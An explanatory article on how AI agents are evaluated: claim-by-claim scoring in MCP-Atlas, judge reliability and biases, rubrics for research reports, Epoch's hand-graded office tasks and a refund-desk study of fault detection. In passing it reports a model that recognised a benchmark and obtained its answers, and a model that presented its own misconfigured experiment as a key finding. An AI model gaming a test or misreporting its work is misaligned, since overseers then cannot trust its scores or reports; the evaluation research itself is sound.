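MCP-Atlas tests agents on requests for several things stored in different places. People who use an agent at work are more likely to make such requests than to ask for a single obscure fact. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents discover and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of related tools, such as tools for searching a company's notes or querying a database.

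*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 tasks that use 36 servers and 220 tools. A typical task needs three to six tool calls, usually on more than one server. In about a third of the tasks, the right next call depends on what an earlier one returned. The request never names a tool. In each task the agent can use 10 to 25 tools but needs only three to seven. The rest are distractors, often from the same servers, so recognising the right server isn't enough to identify the right tool.

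The servers are real but run in isolated containers. When a task uses documents or databases, Scale AI loads them with fixed data. In these tasks, the agent only reads information and never sends a message or changes a record. This avoids the music shop's problem of pretend refunds, but a high score is therefore no evidence that an agent can carry out a refund.

Scale AI publishes one task in full. A user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and the date and locality of their company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent has 15 tools and needs three of them, one to search research papers and two to search and query the company's notes in Notion. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper, but it looked for the campaigns in an unrelated store of records, found only information about a construction company, and told the user the data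 wasn't available. GPT-5 queried the right database and found that three campaigns were tied.

### Marking one claim at a time

Each task comes with a list of claims, which are separate facts that a correct answer must contain. Tasks have 4.7 claims on average. The Castleman task has five: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie at 15%, the three starting dates and the three localities. Each task also has a reference trajectory, a short sequence of tool calls that solves it. This is only for analysing failures, so an agent that finds the facts another way still gets full marks.

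The judge handles each claim in a separate call. It receives the user's request, the agent's final response, one claim and the marking guidance, and returns a mark with a short explanation:

- 1 if the response contains the fact and has it right
- 0.5 if the response covers the fact partly
- 0 if the fact is missing or wrong

For numbers, the prompt accepts values within 5% of the claim. The average of the marks is called coverage:

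coverage = sum of the claim marks / number of claims

A response passes if its coverage is at least 0.75, and a model's pass rate is the share of tasks it passes. On the Castleman task, GLM 4.5 got marks of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its coverage was 0.4 and it failed. GPT-5 got all five marks and passed.

#### A terse answer and a long one

Suppose the director of a small charity asks two agents which of the charity's shops sold the most in March, how much that shop took in, who manages it, when its lease ends and what the monthly rent is.

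The first writes: "Leeds, £18,400. Manager: Priya Nair. Lease ends 30 September 2027. Rent £1,450 a month."

The second writes four friendly paragraphs. It explains how it compared the shops, reports that Leeds came first with £18,400, credits Priya Nair and her team, discusses the weaker results in York and Hull, and offers to draw a chart. It never mentions the lease or the rent.

| Claim | Terse answer | Long answer |
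|---|---|---|
| The Leeds shop sold the most in March | 1 | 1 |
| It took £18,400 | 1 | 1 |
| Priya Nair manages it | 1 | 1 |
| The lease ends on 30 September 2027 | 1 | 0 |
| The rent is £1,450 a month | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1.0 (pass) | 0.6 (fail) |

A judge that gives one overall mark might well prefer the second reply, which is warmer and appears more thorough. Bandi and colleagues criticize two earlier benchmarks, MCP-Bench and LiveMCPBench, for having a judge rate the response as a whole. They argue that a verbose response may then get a different mark from a terse one with the same facts. Judges do have such biases, and asking about one fact at a time leaves less room for them, because a warm tone does not supply a missing date.

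Half marks weaken this protection. If the long answer had added that the lease "runs until 2027" and that the rent is "under £2,000", the judge might give each 0.5. Coverage would then be 4/5, or 0.8, and the answer would pass, although the director still wouldn't know when the lease ends or what the shop pays.

### How well the claim marks match human marks

For the February 2026 version, Bandi and colleagues had three people mark the claims in a random sample of 100 tasks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the majority 78% of the time. They call this agreement substantial, but it is low for facts that are meant to be unambiguous. The figure also doesn't separate false passes from false fails.

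The pass mark absorbs some of these errors. Suppose a judge gets each claim wrong 10% of the time, independently, and gives no half marks. On a five-claim task, which requires four claims to pass:

- an answer with all five facts passes 92% of the time
- an answer with four facts passes 69% of the time
- an answer with three facts passes 14% of the time

A judge that gave one overall verdict with the same 10% error rate would pass the perfect answer 90% of the time, which is hardly different. Splitting the task into claims therefore helps mainly if the judge makes fewer errors on small questions than on large ones. If the 22% of disagreements were all outright errors by the judge, a perfect answer would pass only 70% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since some disagreements must be over half marks.

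Evidence from other benchmarks favours small questions with two possible answers. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, each criterion is a short true-or-false statement. The judge matched the consensus of human annotators on 89.9% of 278 decisions. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed (16%) and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed (8%). *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared marking research reports with and without a middle mark. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no marks and 0.53 to 0.57 when a middle mark was allowed. Some of that drop is expected, because three options give more ways to disagree. Still, MCP-Atlas might get more reliable marks by dropping the half mark and splitting a claim such as the one about the three starting dates into three claims.

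Scale AI replaced the judge in April 2026, so the 78% doesn't describe the current scores. A later version of the paper compares three judges on the answers of 20 models. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. A single model's score moved by up to 4.6 points, several times the largest shift on HyperBrowseComp. The top model stayed first with every judge, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge. There is no obvious sign that judges favour models from their own family. Opus 4.7 got its lowest score from Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked lower with itself as judge than with either of the other two.

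### Results and current leaders

In the first published results, Claude Opus 4.5 led with a pass rate of 62.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 54.1% and GPT-5 with 44.5%. Most failures came before the agent wrote its answer. On average, 57% of a model's failed tasks involved mistakes with tools, most often not calling any, and 30% involved misunderstanding the task or stopping early. The agent made the right calls and then wrote a wrong answer in only 8.5% of failures.

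By late October 2026 the leaders were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (88.1%), Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (87.2%) and Claude Opus 5 (85.8%). Each score has a margin of about two points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain.

The old and new scores are not comparable. In April, Scale AI introduced the new judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54.1% to 70.3% and Opus 4.5 from 62.3% to 69.8%, which put Gemini slightly ahead. Gemini's 16-point gain is larger than the gap between most neighbours on the list. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

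Changing the pass mark can reverse comparisons between individual models, although rankings across all 20 models barely change, as Bandi and colleagues report. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.5 by 70.6% to 69.8% at a pass mark of 0.75, but trails by 48.9% to 53.9% at 0.90, where an answer must be nearly complete. Even the leading model, the first Muse Spark, drops from 82.2% to 71.2%. The score at 0.90 is more relevant for someone who needs complete answers.

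### What a claim list can leave out

A claim list defines success, and its writer may include too much or too little. In the Castleman task, the user asked for the paper's abstract, but the first claim requires the title, so an agent that supplied exactly what the user wanted could lose a mark. Some lists include intermediate steps. One claim in the public half of Scale AI's *MCP-Atlas* dataset is "The year after 2009 was 2010", which a person who simply gives the right answer would have no reason to write. Such claims penalise terse answers, which is close to the problem that claim scoring is supposed to solve.

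As with Langfuse's list of required facts, false statements outside the list don't lower the score. A tester could catch them with one more judge call that looks for claims the tool results don't support, but that judge would need the transcript.

Every claim also counts equally. An agent that gets the rent wrong still passes with 0.8, even if the director asked mainly because the rent is due. The judge doesn't check what the response emphasises either. GPT-5's answer to the Castleman task got full marks, but it presents one campaign as the winner and mentions the tie in a note near the end, where a hurried reader might miss it. For tasks like these, the tester could mark some claims as essential and fail any response that misses one.

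### Facts that change and answers that leak

A reference answer that was correct when written can later become wrong. MCP-Atlas avoids questions whose answers change over time and keeps the data in its databases fixed, but live services still change their interfaces, limit requests or go offline. An agent may then fail a task it could have solved a month earlier. HyperBrowseComp records when each source was accessed and includes time limits in the wording where needed. It also excludes posts by individual social media users, partly because such posts tend to disappear.

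BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so every agent searches the same pages and testers can change one part of the setup at a time. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a better search tool and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. A BrowseComp score therefore measures the model together with its search tool. A fixed collection is less realistic, though, because agents in ordinary use search a web that changes.

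A correct answer also doesn't show how the agent got it, and the agent may have remembered the fact from training. Aji and colleagues tried their 500 candidate questions on seven models without internet access, and 121 of the questions got a correct answer from at least one model. The team removed 77 of these and kept those where the correct answer looked like a lucky guess, such as naming the right city by chance. An agent can also find the answer key, since benchmark answers spread through papers and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that one of the company's models recognised the test and obtained answers to it.

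Scale AI keeps half of the MCP-Atlas tasks private for this reason. Most models do better on the public half. GPT-5.4, for instance, passes 75.4% of the public tasks and, by subtraction, 65.8% of the private ones. The public tasks are probably easier. Leaked answers could also cause such a gap, but o3-pro, which OpenAI released before the benchmark existed, has a gap nearly as large (48.8% on public tasks and 40.2% on private ones).

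A tester can't tell from the final response alone whether an agent found its answer through legitimate research. BrowseComp-Plus makes this fairly easy to check because people have already marked which documents support each answer, so software can count how many of them the agent retrieved. An agent that answers correctly without retrieving any of them has either remembered the fact, guessed it or found it somewhere it shouldn't have looked.

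## Research reports: scoring work that has no single right answer

A judge can mark an answer to a BrowseComp question reliably because the question has only one correct answer. Research agents often produce reports of several pages on open questions, which are harder to mark. Suppose a bicycle maker asks for a report on the German market for electric cargo bikes. One good report might concentrate on prices and rival manufacturers, and another on city subsidies and delivery firms. The two could share few facts and still be equally useful. *How Similarweb Evaluates Long-Form Agent Research Reports with LangSmith* (Korni, 2026) describes this difficulty at Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. A judge that compares a report with a reference report would reward similarity instead of quality, so the tester has to define success before a judge can measure it.

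### Anthropic's judge for its research agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether to search further and writes the report, and a final agent adds the citations. Anthropic uses an LLM judge to grade the report against a rubric of five criteria.

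| Criterion | What the judge asks | What the judge needs besides the request and the report |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Do the claims match the sources? | The sources |
| Citation accuracy | Do the cited sources match the claims? | The cited sources |
| Completeness | Does the report cover everything the user requested? | Nothing |
| Source quality | Did the agent prefer primary sources to weaker secondary ones? | Some knowledge of which sources were available |
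| Tool efficiency | Did the agent use the right tools a reasonable number of times? | The transcript |

Completeness is the only criterion in Anthropic's rubric that a judge can score from the request and the report alone. The judge has to open the sources to check the claims, and the report doesn't show how many needless searches the agent made. The rubric therefore combines a black-box test with a check on the agent's process.

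Anthropic first tried several judges that each graded one component. It found that a single call with a single prompt, which returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass-or-fail grade, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgements. The article gives no figures for either result. Anthropic's 2026 guide instead recommends a separate judge for each criterion. Each approach may suit a different purpose. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once can weigh a report's strengths against its weaknesses, much as a human reviewer does. Separate judges show which part of a report is weak, but their scores still have to be combined, and each judge has to read the long report again. A tester who has human grades for a sample of reports can try both methods on the sample and keep the one that agrees better with those grades.

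The single judge worked especially well when a question had a clear answer, such as which three pharmaceutical companies have the largest research budgets. Grading such answers is much like grading BrowseComp, so the judge's success there is little evidence of how well it grades a market report.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. The advantage was greatest on questions that split into many independent searches, such as listing every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A test with fewer questions of that kind would probably show a smaller gain.

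#### Twenty questions and a few human testers

Anthropic began with about 20 questions that reflected real use. This was enough because early changes had large effects. One change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, which is 16 successes out of 20 instead of 6. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 27 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points. A rise from 70% to 75% is one extra success and could easily be luck.

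Human testers noticed a problem that the automated tests had missed. The early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that publish low-quality articles designed to rank highly in search results, over better sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. A report built on content farms can do well on the first two criteria, since its claims may all match its sources. Anthropic does not say whether the rubric already included source quality at the time. Adding guidance on sources to the agents' prompts helped fix the problem.

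The testers had an advantage over the judge because they looked at many reports and could see a pattern. A weak source may be a reasonable choice in one report, but using the same kind of source in every report is a fault in the agent. A judge that grades each report separately cannot detect that fault.

### What the reader needs the report for

According to Anthropic's 2026 guide, how complete and well sourced research must be depends on whether it is for a market scan, the checks before a company takeover or a scientific report. If the bicycle maker wants to know which German firms to watch, a list with rough sales figures may be enough, and leaving out a firm is the worst mistake. If it plans to buy one of those firms, a wrong figure for the firm's debts matters far more than a missing competitor.

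The guide suggests combining several checks. One judge can test whether the agent's sources support its claims, another whether the report includes the key facts, and a third whether the sources are authoritative or were just the first search results. Code can check a figure such as a company's quarterly revenue. An LLM judge can also assess whether the whole report is coherent.

Experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, which limits what a judge's agreement with a human grade can show. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared LLM judges' choices between two chatbot answers with people's choices. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice in 85% of cases, about as often as two people agreed with each other (81%). But the answers were far shorter than a research report, and a reader could compare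 two of them in a few minutes. A tester evaluating a judge of reports should have at least two experts grade the same reports, because a judge that agrees with one expert 75% of the time is excellent if a second expert agrees with the first equally often, but poor if the second expert does so 95% of the time.

### Breaking quality into criteria

Most of the recent tests of research agents replace the overall grade with a long list of specific criteria for each task. ResearchRubrics, the 2025 benchmark discussed earlier with MCP-Atlas, has more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for about 100 research requests. The project took over 2,800 hours of human work. Each request has its own criteria, roughly 25 on average, because the requirements for a good answer differ so much between requests.

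The criteria cover what the user explicitly requests and what an expert would expect the report to include anyway. For the cargo bike report, a German analyst might expect a mention of city subsidies for buyers, even if the client has never heard of them. When the benchmark came out, Google's and OpenAI's research agents met under 68% of the criteria on average. They failed mostly because they missed unstated requirements or reasoned poorly about the information they found.

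Experts also give each criterion a weight, and the weight is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The usual way to combine the marks is

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights,

where the mark is 1 if the description fits the report and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the largest manufacturers, 3 for giving their sales, 1 for a clear summary and −4 for presenting a forecast as an actual result. A report that names the manufacturers and gives their sales but has no clear summary scores 8/9, or 89%. If it also presents a forecast as a result, it scores 4/9, or 44%. Negative criteria thus fill part of the gap in MCP-Atlas's claim lists, which let a response add false statements at no cost. They only catch the mistakes that the rubric's writer foresaw.

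#### Writing a criterion that two people would mark alike

Anthropic warns that a vague rubric produces inconsistent verdicts. The guide's two-expert test for a good task also works for a single criterion, and the table shows it applied to the cargo bike report.

| First draft | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| The report is comprehensive. | Two experts may expect different things. | The report covers private buyers, delivery firms and city subsidies. |
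| The report names the largest manufacturer and explains its lead. | A report may do one and not the other. | Two criteria, one for the name and one for the explanation. |
| The report is well sourced. | The judge doesn't know how many sources to require, or of what kind. | Every market share comes with a named source and a year. |
| The report forecasts prices for 2030. | The client never asked for a forecast. | Add the forecast to the request, or drop the criterion. |

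The last row follows from another of Anthropic's rules, that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Anthropic found a breach of this rule in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. Some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the test checked for it in a specific place, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail.

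A tester can include a requirement that the request doesn't mention if several experts name it without prompting. A market report that omits a large subsidy has a gap even if the client never asked about subsidies, and a rubric with no criterion for the subsidy would reward agents for doing only what the client already knew to ask for. If only the rubric's author thinks of the requirement, the criterion measures whether the agent shares that author's interests.

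### How Similarweb lost a week to its own rubric

Even a carefully written rubric can reward the wrong thing. Similarweb's agent answers questions about web traffic, sometimes with long reports. The judge scores each report on several criteria, using descriptions of what particular scores mean for each one, and explains each score in a sentence. For the use of outside sources, a report gets 0.0 if it relies only on Similarweb's own data, 0.3 if it refers vaguely to "industry reports", 0.8 if it cites several named sources with dates and figures, and 1.0 if it uses many such sources and works them well into the argument.

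Korni, an engineer at the company, recounts that the overall score dropped after a small change to the agent's prompt. The team undid the change, tried another version and tested again, but the score still didn't match their own reading of the reports, which looked good. After most of a week, someone read the judge's comments on the separate criteria and found two changes that the average had hidden. The new reports cited more sources, which raised the score for breadth, but the sources were vague, which lowered the score for attribution.

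The team decided it wanted named sources tied to specific claims and rewrote the description accordingly. Under the new description, the score for one unchanged report with nine references, most of them unnamed, fell from 0.7 to 0.3.

Korni concludes that the original change to the agent was fine and the rubric was at fault. But the drop in the score may have been partly deserved, because the new reports cited vaguer sources, which the rewritten rubric penalises more heavily than the old one did. Korni doesn't report how the changed agent scored under the new rubric. The comments were useful either way, because they led the company to decide what kind of sourcing it wanted rather than argue about one number.

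The rubric also rewarded conciseness more clearly than completeness, so reports became shorter even when the user had asked for strategic research with caveats and an account of the method. Before accepting a change, Similarweb now runs a small test, treats the result as a signal, and reads the comments and transcripts. It then runs the full test with repetitions and compares the new reports with a saved earlier set.

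### One pair of reports, two winners

A tester who has reliable scores for each criterion still has to combine them. Suppose two agents write the cargo bike report, and a judge scores each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, coverage and sourcing. Report A has few mistakes but leaves out several manufacturers, while Report B mentions nearly all of them but has more mistakes.

The tester considers two sets of weights. The first suits a market scan, where omitting a firm is a serious fault. The second suits a client who is about to buy a company and needs reliable figures.

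| | Accuracy | Coverage | Sourcing | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A's scores | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Report B's scores | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | | |
| Weights for a market scan | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.73 | **0.78** |
| Weights for a purchase | 50% | 20% | 30% | **0.81** | 0.71 |

B wins the first comparison and A wins the second, with the same reports and the same judge. A is ahead by 0.2 on both accuracy and sourcing, and B is ahead by 0.3 on coverage. If *w* is the weight on coverage, B wins when

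0.3*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 0.4.

A wins only if coverage gets less than 40% of the weight, and a weight on either side of that threshold is reasonable. Equal weighting is also a choice that favours A, because it gives coverage 33%.

Some rubrics contain weights that nobody chose. If a rubric has 30 criteria on facts to include, six on analysis and four on presentation, and every criterion counts the same, facts make up 75% of the score. Criteria on facts are the easiest to write, which may tilt long rubrics toward facts.

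A tester can also set minimum scores, which Anthropic describes as an option for combining graders. If accuracy is essential, the tester might require an accuracy score of at least 0.8, then rank the reports that pass by their weighted scores. Report B would fail under both sets of weights. Minimums suit faults that good work elsewhere can't make up for, but a small scoring error near the minimum can make a report fail.

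The mix of tests can change the order of real models in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. A company choosing a programming agent by score would pick Astra if it used the full index and Fable if it used the software engineering benchmarks.

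Testers should therefore fix their weights before they see any results, and publish the score for each criterion along with the total so that readers can apply their own weights. It also helps to report whether the agents' ranking changes under several other plausible sets of weights.

### Length, order and the judge's own writing

When a judge has no reference answer to check against, features that have little to do with quality can more easily sway its verdict. Zheng and colleagues described three such biases in 2023. The models they used are now long out of date, but all three biases still matter for test design.

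#### Length

A judge may prefer a longer answer even if the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had a model reword the list, and put the reworded items in front of the original ones. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the longer answers in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

In a research report, a judge can easily mistake length for coverage. Suppose report B is twice as long as report A, and the judge scores B's coverage at 0.9 when it should be 0.8. With the weights for a market scan, that error adds 0.05 to B's total. This is B's entire lead over A, so the reports would have tied without the error.

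One remedy is to estimate the effect of length on the judge's choices and remove it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a test in which a judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the chatbot's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question, then calculates what the result would be if the two answers were equally long. When one model was told to be brief or wordy, its win rate ranged from 23% to 64% before the correction and from 42% to 52% after it.

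Correcting scores for length is less suitable for research reports, because a longer report often contains more of what the client needs. Removing the whole effect of length would penalise an agent for covering the subject properly. Specific criteria, like the claims in MCP-Atlas, protect better against a judge's bias toward longer answers. The tester could also state a word limit in the request, which makes the reports comparable and reflects how much the client is willing to read.

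A rubric that penalizes length can do as much harm as a judge that favors long reports, as Similarweb's shortened reports show. The wording of the criteria caused the problem there, so using a different judge model would probably not have helped.

#### Order

When a judge compares two reports, it may favour the one it reads first. Zheng and colleagues tested this by showing judges pairs of answers in both orders. The same model had written both answers to the same question, so they were usually about equally good. With a standard prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and Claude v1 did so for only 24%.

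To control for order bias, the tester shows the judge each pair of reports in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. A report wins only if it wins both times. Otherwise the tester records a tie. Similarweb's comparisons with a saved earlier report need this control, because if the judge favors the first report it sees and always sees the new one second, every change could look like a failure. Many ties suggest that the reports are too close for the judge to separate.

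The order of the reports matters less if the judge scores them one at a time. But separate scores are harder to keep consistent, because the judge has no other report for comparison when it decides whether one deserves a 0.7. Similarweb's rubric includes score descriptions to help keep the scores consistent.

#### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text written by the same model. This bias is hard to measure because the model might have written the better report, so the tester needs human verdicts on the same pairs. If people pick a model's report in 50% of comparisons and the model, acting as judge, picks it in 60%, the ten-point difference suggests bias.

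Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored its own answers by about 10% and Claude v1 by 25%, while GPT-3.5 did not favor its own. They had too little data to say whether the bias was real. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on actual office work, current models preferred their own output to better work by people.

This finding contrasts with those of HyperBrowseComp and MCP-Atlas, where judges had known facts to check and showed little sign of favouring answers from their own model family. A judge of an open report has to rely more on its own standards for good work, and an agent built on the same model probably applied those standards while writing. For example, a model that treats crowded charts as informative would include them when writing a report and rate them highly when judging it.

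Using a judge from another developer removes the most direct form of this bias. Models from different developers can still favor similar responses, though, and this can only be detected by comparing the judge's grades with human grades.

### Epoch's test of real office work

Epoch AI avoided judge bias by having people grade the work. Its tests include research that has no single right answer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

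In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the graders used a rubric based on what Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues point out that a model scoring 65% hasn't necessarily done 65% of the job, because it may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. When they asked for a chart in Epoch's style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1's chart was so crowded that it failed to communicate, while the human designer's was simple and clear.

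GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a small trial experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that read only the final report might well have praised the finding, since it includes a precise number and answers the research question. To notice the error, the judge would need to see the experiment's settings and have enough experience to suspect them.

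#### A gap of 17 points between two similar models

The second round, in November, again tested six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand, although the two are roughly tied for the lead on Epoch's benchmark index. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

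Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, which is a lower standard than an employee's. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. It is hard to write yes-or-no criteria for such faults before seeing the work. A rubric can require a report to state its main finding, but the grader has to understand the subject to tell whether the agent chose the right one.

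Benchmark scores and hand grades diverge partly because benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues observe. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark. Either would let two models tie on the index and still differ in open-ended work.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test has only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average difference has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. A gap of 17 would then be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the true gap could be as small as 4. The grades also reflect one organisation's taste, most obviously in graphic design.

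Another test of professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks, though it did badly at software engineering. They chose 11 fields in which they think the most advanced models will matter most, including chip design, law, finance and biology, and left out others such as government and real estate. This choice weights the overall result toward the included fields. A law firm has good reason to give more attention to the GDPx result, and a research group to Epoch's. Either could learn more by grading both models on a dozen of its own tasks.

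Grading by hand takes more work than running an ordinary benchmark, but Epoch learned from it when it could stop checking. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. It now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work.

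## A simulated refund desk: what a judge can detect from the reply alone

A tester has to know what went wrong in each run to measure how often a judge misses hidden mistakes, such as GPT-6 Astra's in Epoch's test. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) took correct runs from a simulated refund desk, made copies with a single fault in each, and tested whether LLM judges could tell the copies from the originals.

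### Correct runs with one fault added

The desk handles refund requests for an online shop. The customer supplies an email address and an order number. Four of the agent's seven tools retrieve information: the customer's record, the order, the refund policy for the product, and whether the order is eligible for a refund. The other three pay a refund, escalate the case to a person, and reply to the customer. Under a written procedure, the agent must check eligibility before paying, refund exactly the amount the check authorises, and tell the customer only what the tool results support.

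In two of the six scenarios, the customer is due a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent should escalate because the refund period has expired, the product is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it.

A fixed script plays the agent and always follows the procedure. To create a faulty run, Mohammadi's software changes one step of a scripted run and replays the calls in a fresh environment, so the tool results come from running the changed calls. The software records which fault it added and where, so nobody has to label the runs by hand.

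The payment tool issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility. This is realistic, at least by the standards of other benchmarks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that some airline tools in tau2-bench carry out actions that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of a small model's failures there, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

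| Fault | The change to a correct run | End state | Reply to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | Right | Unchanged |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy on a product code that doesn't exist | Right | Unchanged |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Right if a full refund was due, wrong if a fee applied | Unchanged |
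| Ignored result | Refunds the full price when the check authorised less | Wrong | Unchanged |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | Wrong | Promises to get back to the customer |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Right | One sentence longer |

The test set has 400 runs, with 50 for each fault and 100 clean runs. In the 200 runs with one of the first four faults, the reply matches the original's character for character.

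### Why some faults are undetectable from the reply

Suppose a customer is due a full refund of €80. In the clean run, the agent checks that the order is eligible, refunds €80 and tells the customer. In the faulty copy, it skips the check, refunds €80 and sends the same message. A judge that reads only the request and the reply therefore gets the same text both times.

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that a judge flags a run as faulty after reading the text *x*, which consists of the request and the reply. If the clean run gives the judge the text *x*₁ and the faulty copy gives it *x*₂, then an unchanged reply means that *x*₁ = *x*₂, and so

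*f*(*x*₂) − *f*(*x*₁) = 0.

This holds for any *f*, so a better judge model doesn't help. It may be stricter or more lenient, but on average it will flag the faulty run exactly as often as the clean one. Mohammadi's first experiment used settings that minimise randomness. The judge gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both runs in all 151 such pairs.

A reference answer wouldn't help either, because both runs have the same one. The judge needs evidence that differs between the runs. Access to the shop's database would reveal a refund of the wrong amount, but not the skipped check on the €80 order, because the database contains the correct refund whether or not the agent made the check. Only the transcript, or some other log of the agent's look-ups, shows that the check was skipped.

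### Paired discrimination

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags, often called recall, doesn't show whether the faults caused the flags. The judge might have flagged the same runs without them. Mohammadi checks this by subtracting the flags on the clean originals:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A score of 1 means the judge flags every faulty run and none of the originals. A score of 0 means it flags faulty runs and originals equally often.

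For example, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 runs with an invented promise, but also 17 of the 50 originals, which contain no false promise. Its paired discrimination, which subtracts the false-positive rate, is 25/50 − 17/50 = 0.16.

Youden's J, from the music shop section, also subtracts the flag rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty ones, but it doesn't require the two groups to be alike. The reply-only judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, which gives a J of 0.28, but its overall paired discrimination was only 0.16. J is higher mainly because refunds are more common among the faulty runs, and this judge often flags refunds whether or not anything is wrong. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation.

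### One model as two judges

Mohammadi used the same 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 for both main judges. The reply-only judge had to decide whether the reply was a correct and complete resolution. In its prompt, Mohammadi told it not to treat being unable to see the steps as evidence of a failure. The step judge received the whole transcript and had to check each step against the procedure.

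| Fault | Reply-only judge: faulty runs flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: faulty runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% |

The step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination is almost the same as the share of faulty runs it flagged. (The paired figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose originals are among those 100.)

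The reply-only judge detected neither skipped checks nor wrong tools. Without the paired figures, it would seem fairly good at noticing the first and poor at noticing the second, because the two faults can occur in different sets of scenarios. A skipped check or an ignored result can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flags most refunds. A wrong tool or an invented argument can occur in any scenario, including the many escalations that the judge never flags.

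Sorting the faults by end state is also misleading, because it makes the reply-only judge seem to catch the faults that matter most. The judge flagged 84% of the runs with a wrong end state and 45% of the faulty runs with a right one, but 55 of its 105 flags in the first group were on runs whose replies hadn't changed. Paired discrimination was 0.39 for wrong end states and 0.05 for right ones, and all of it came from early stops and invented promises.

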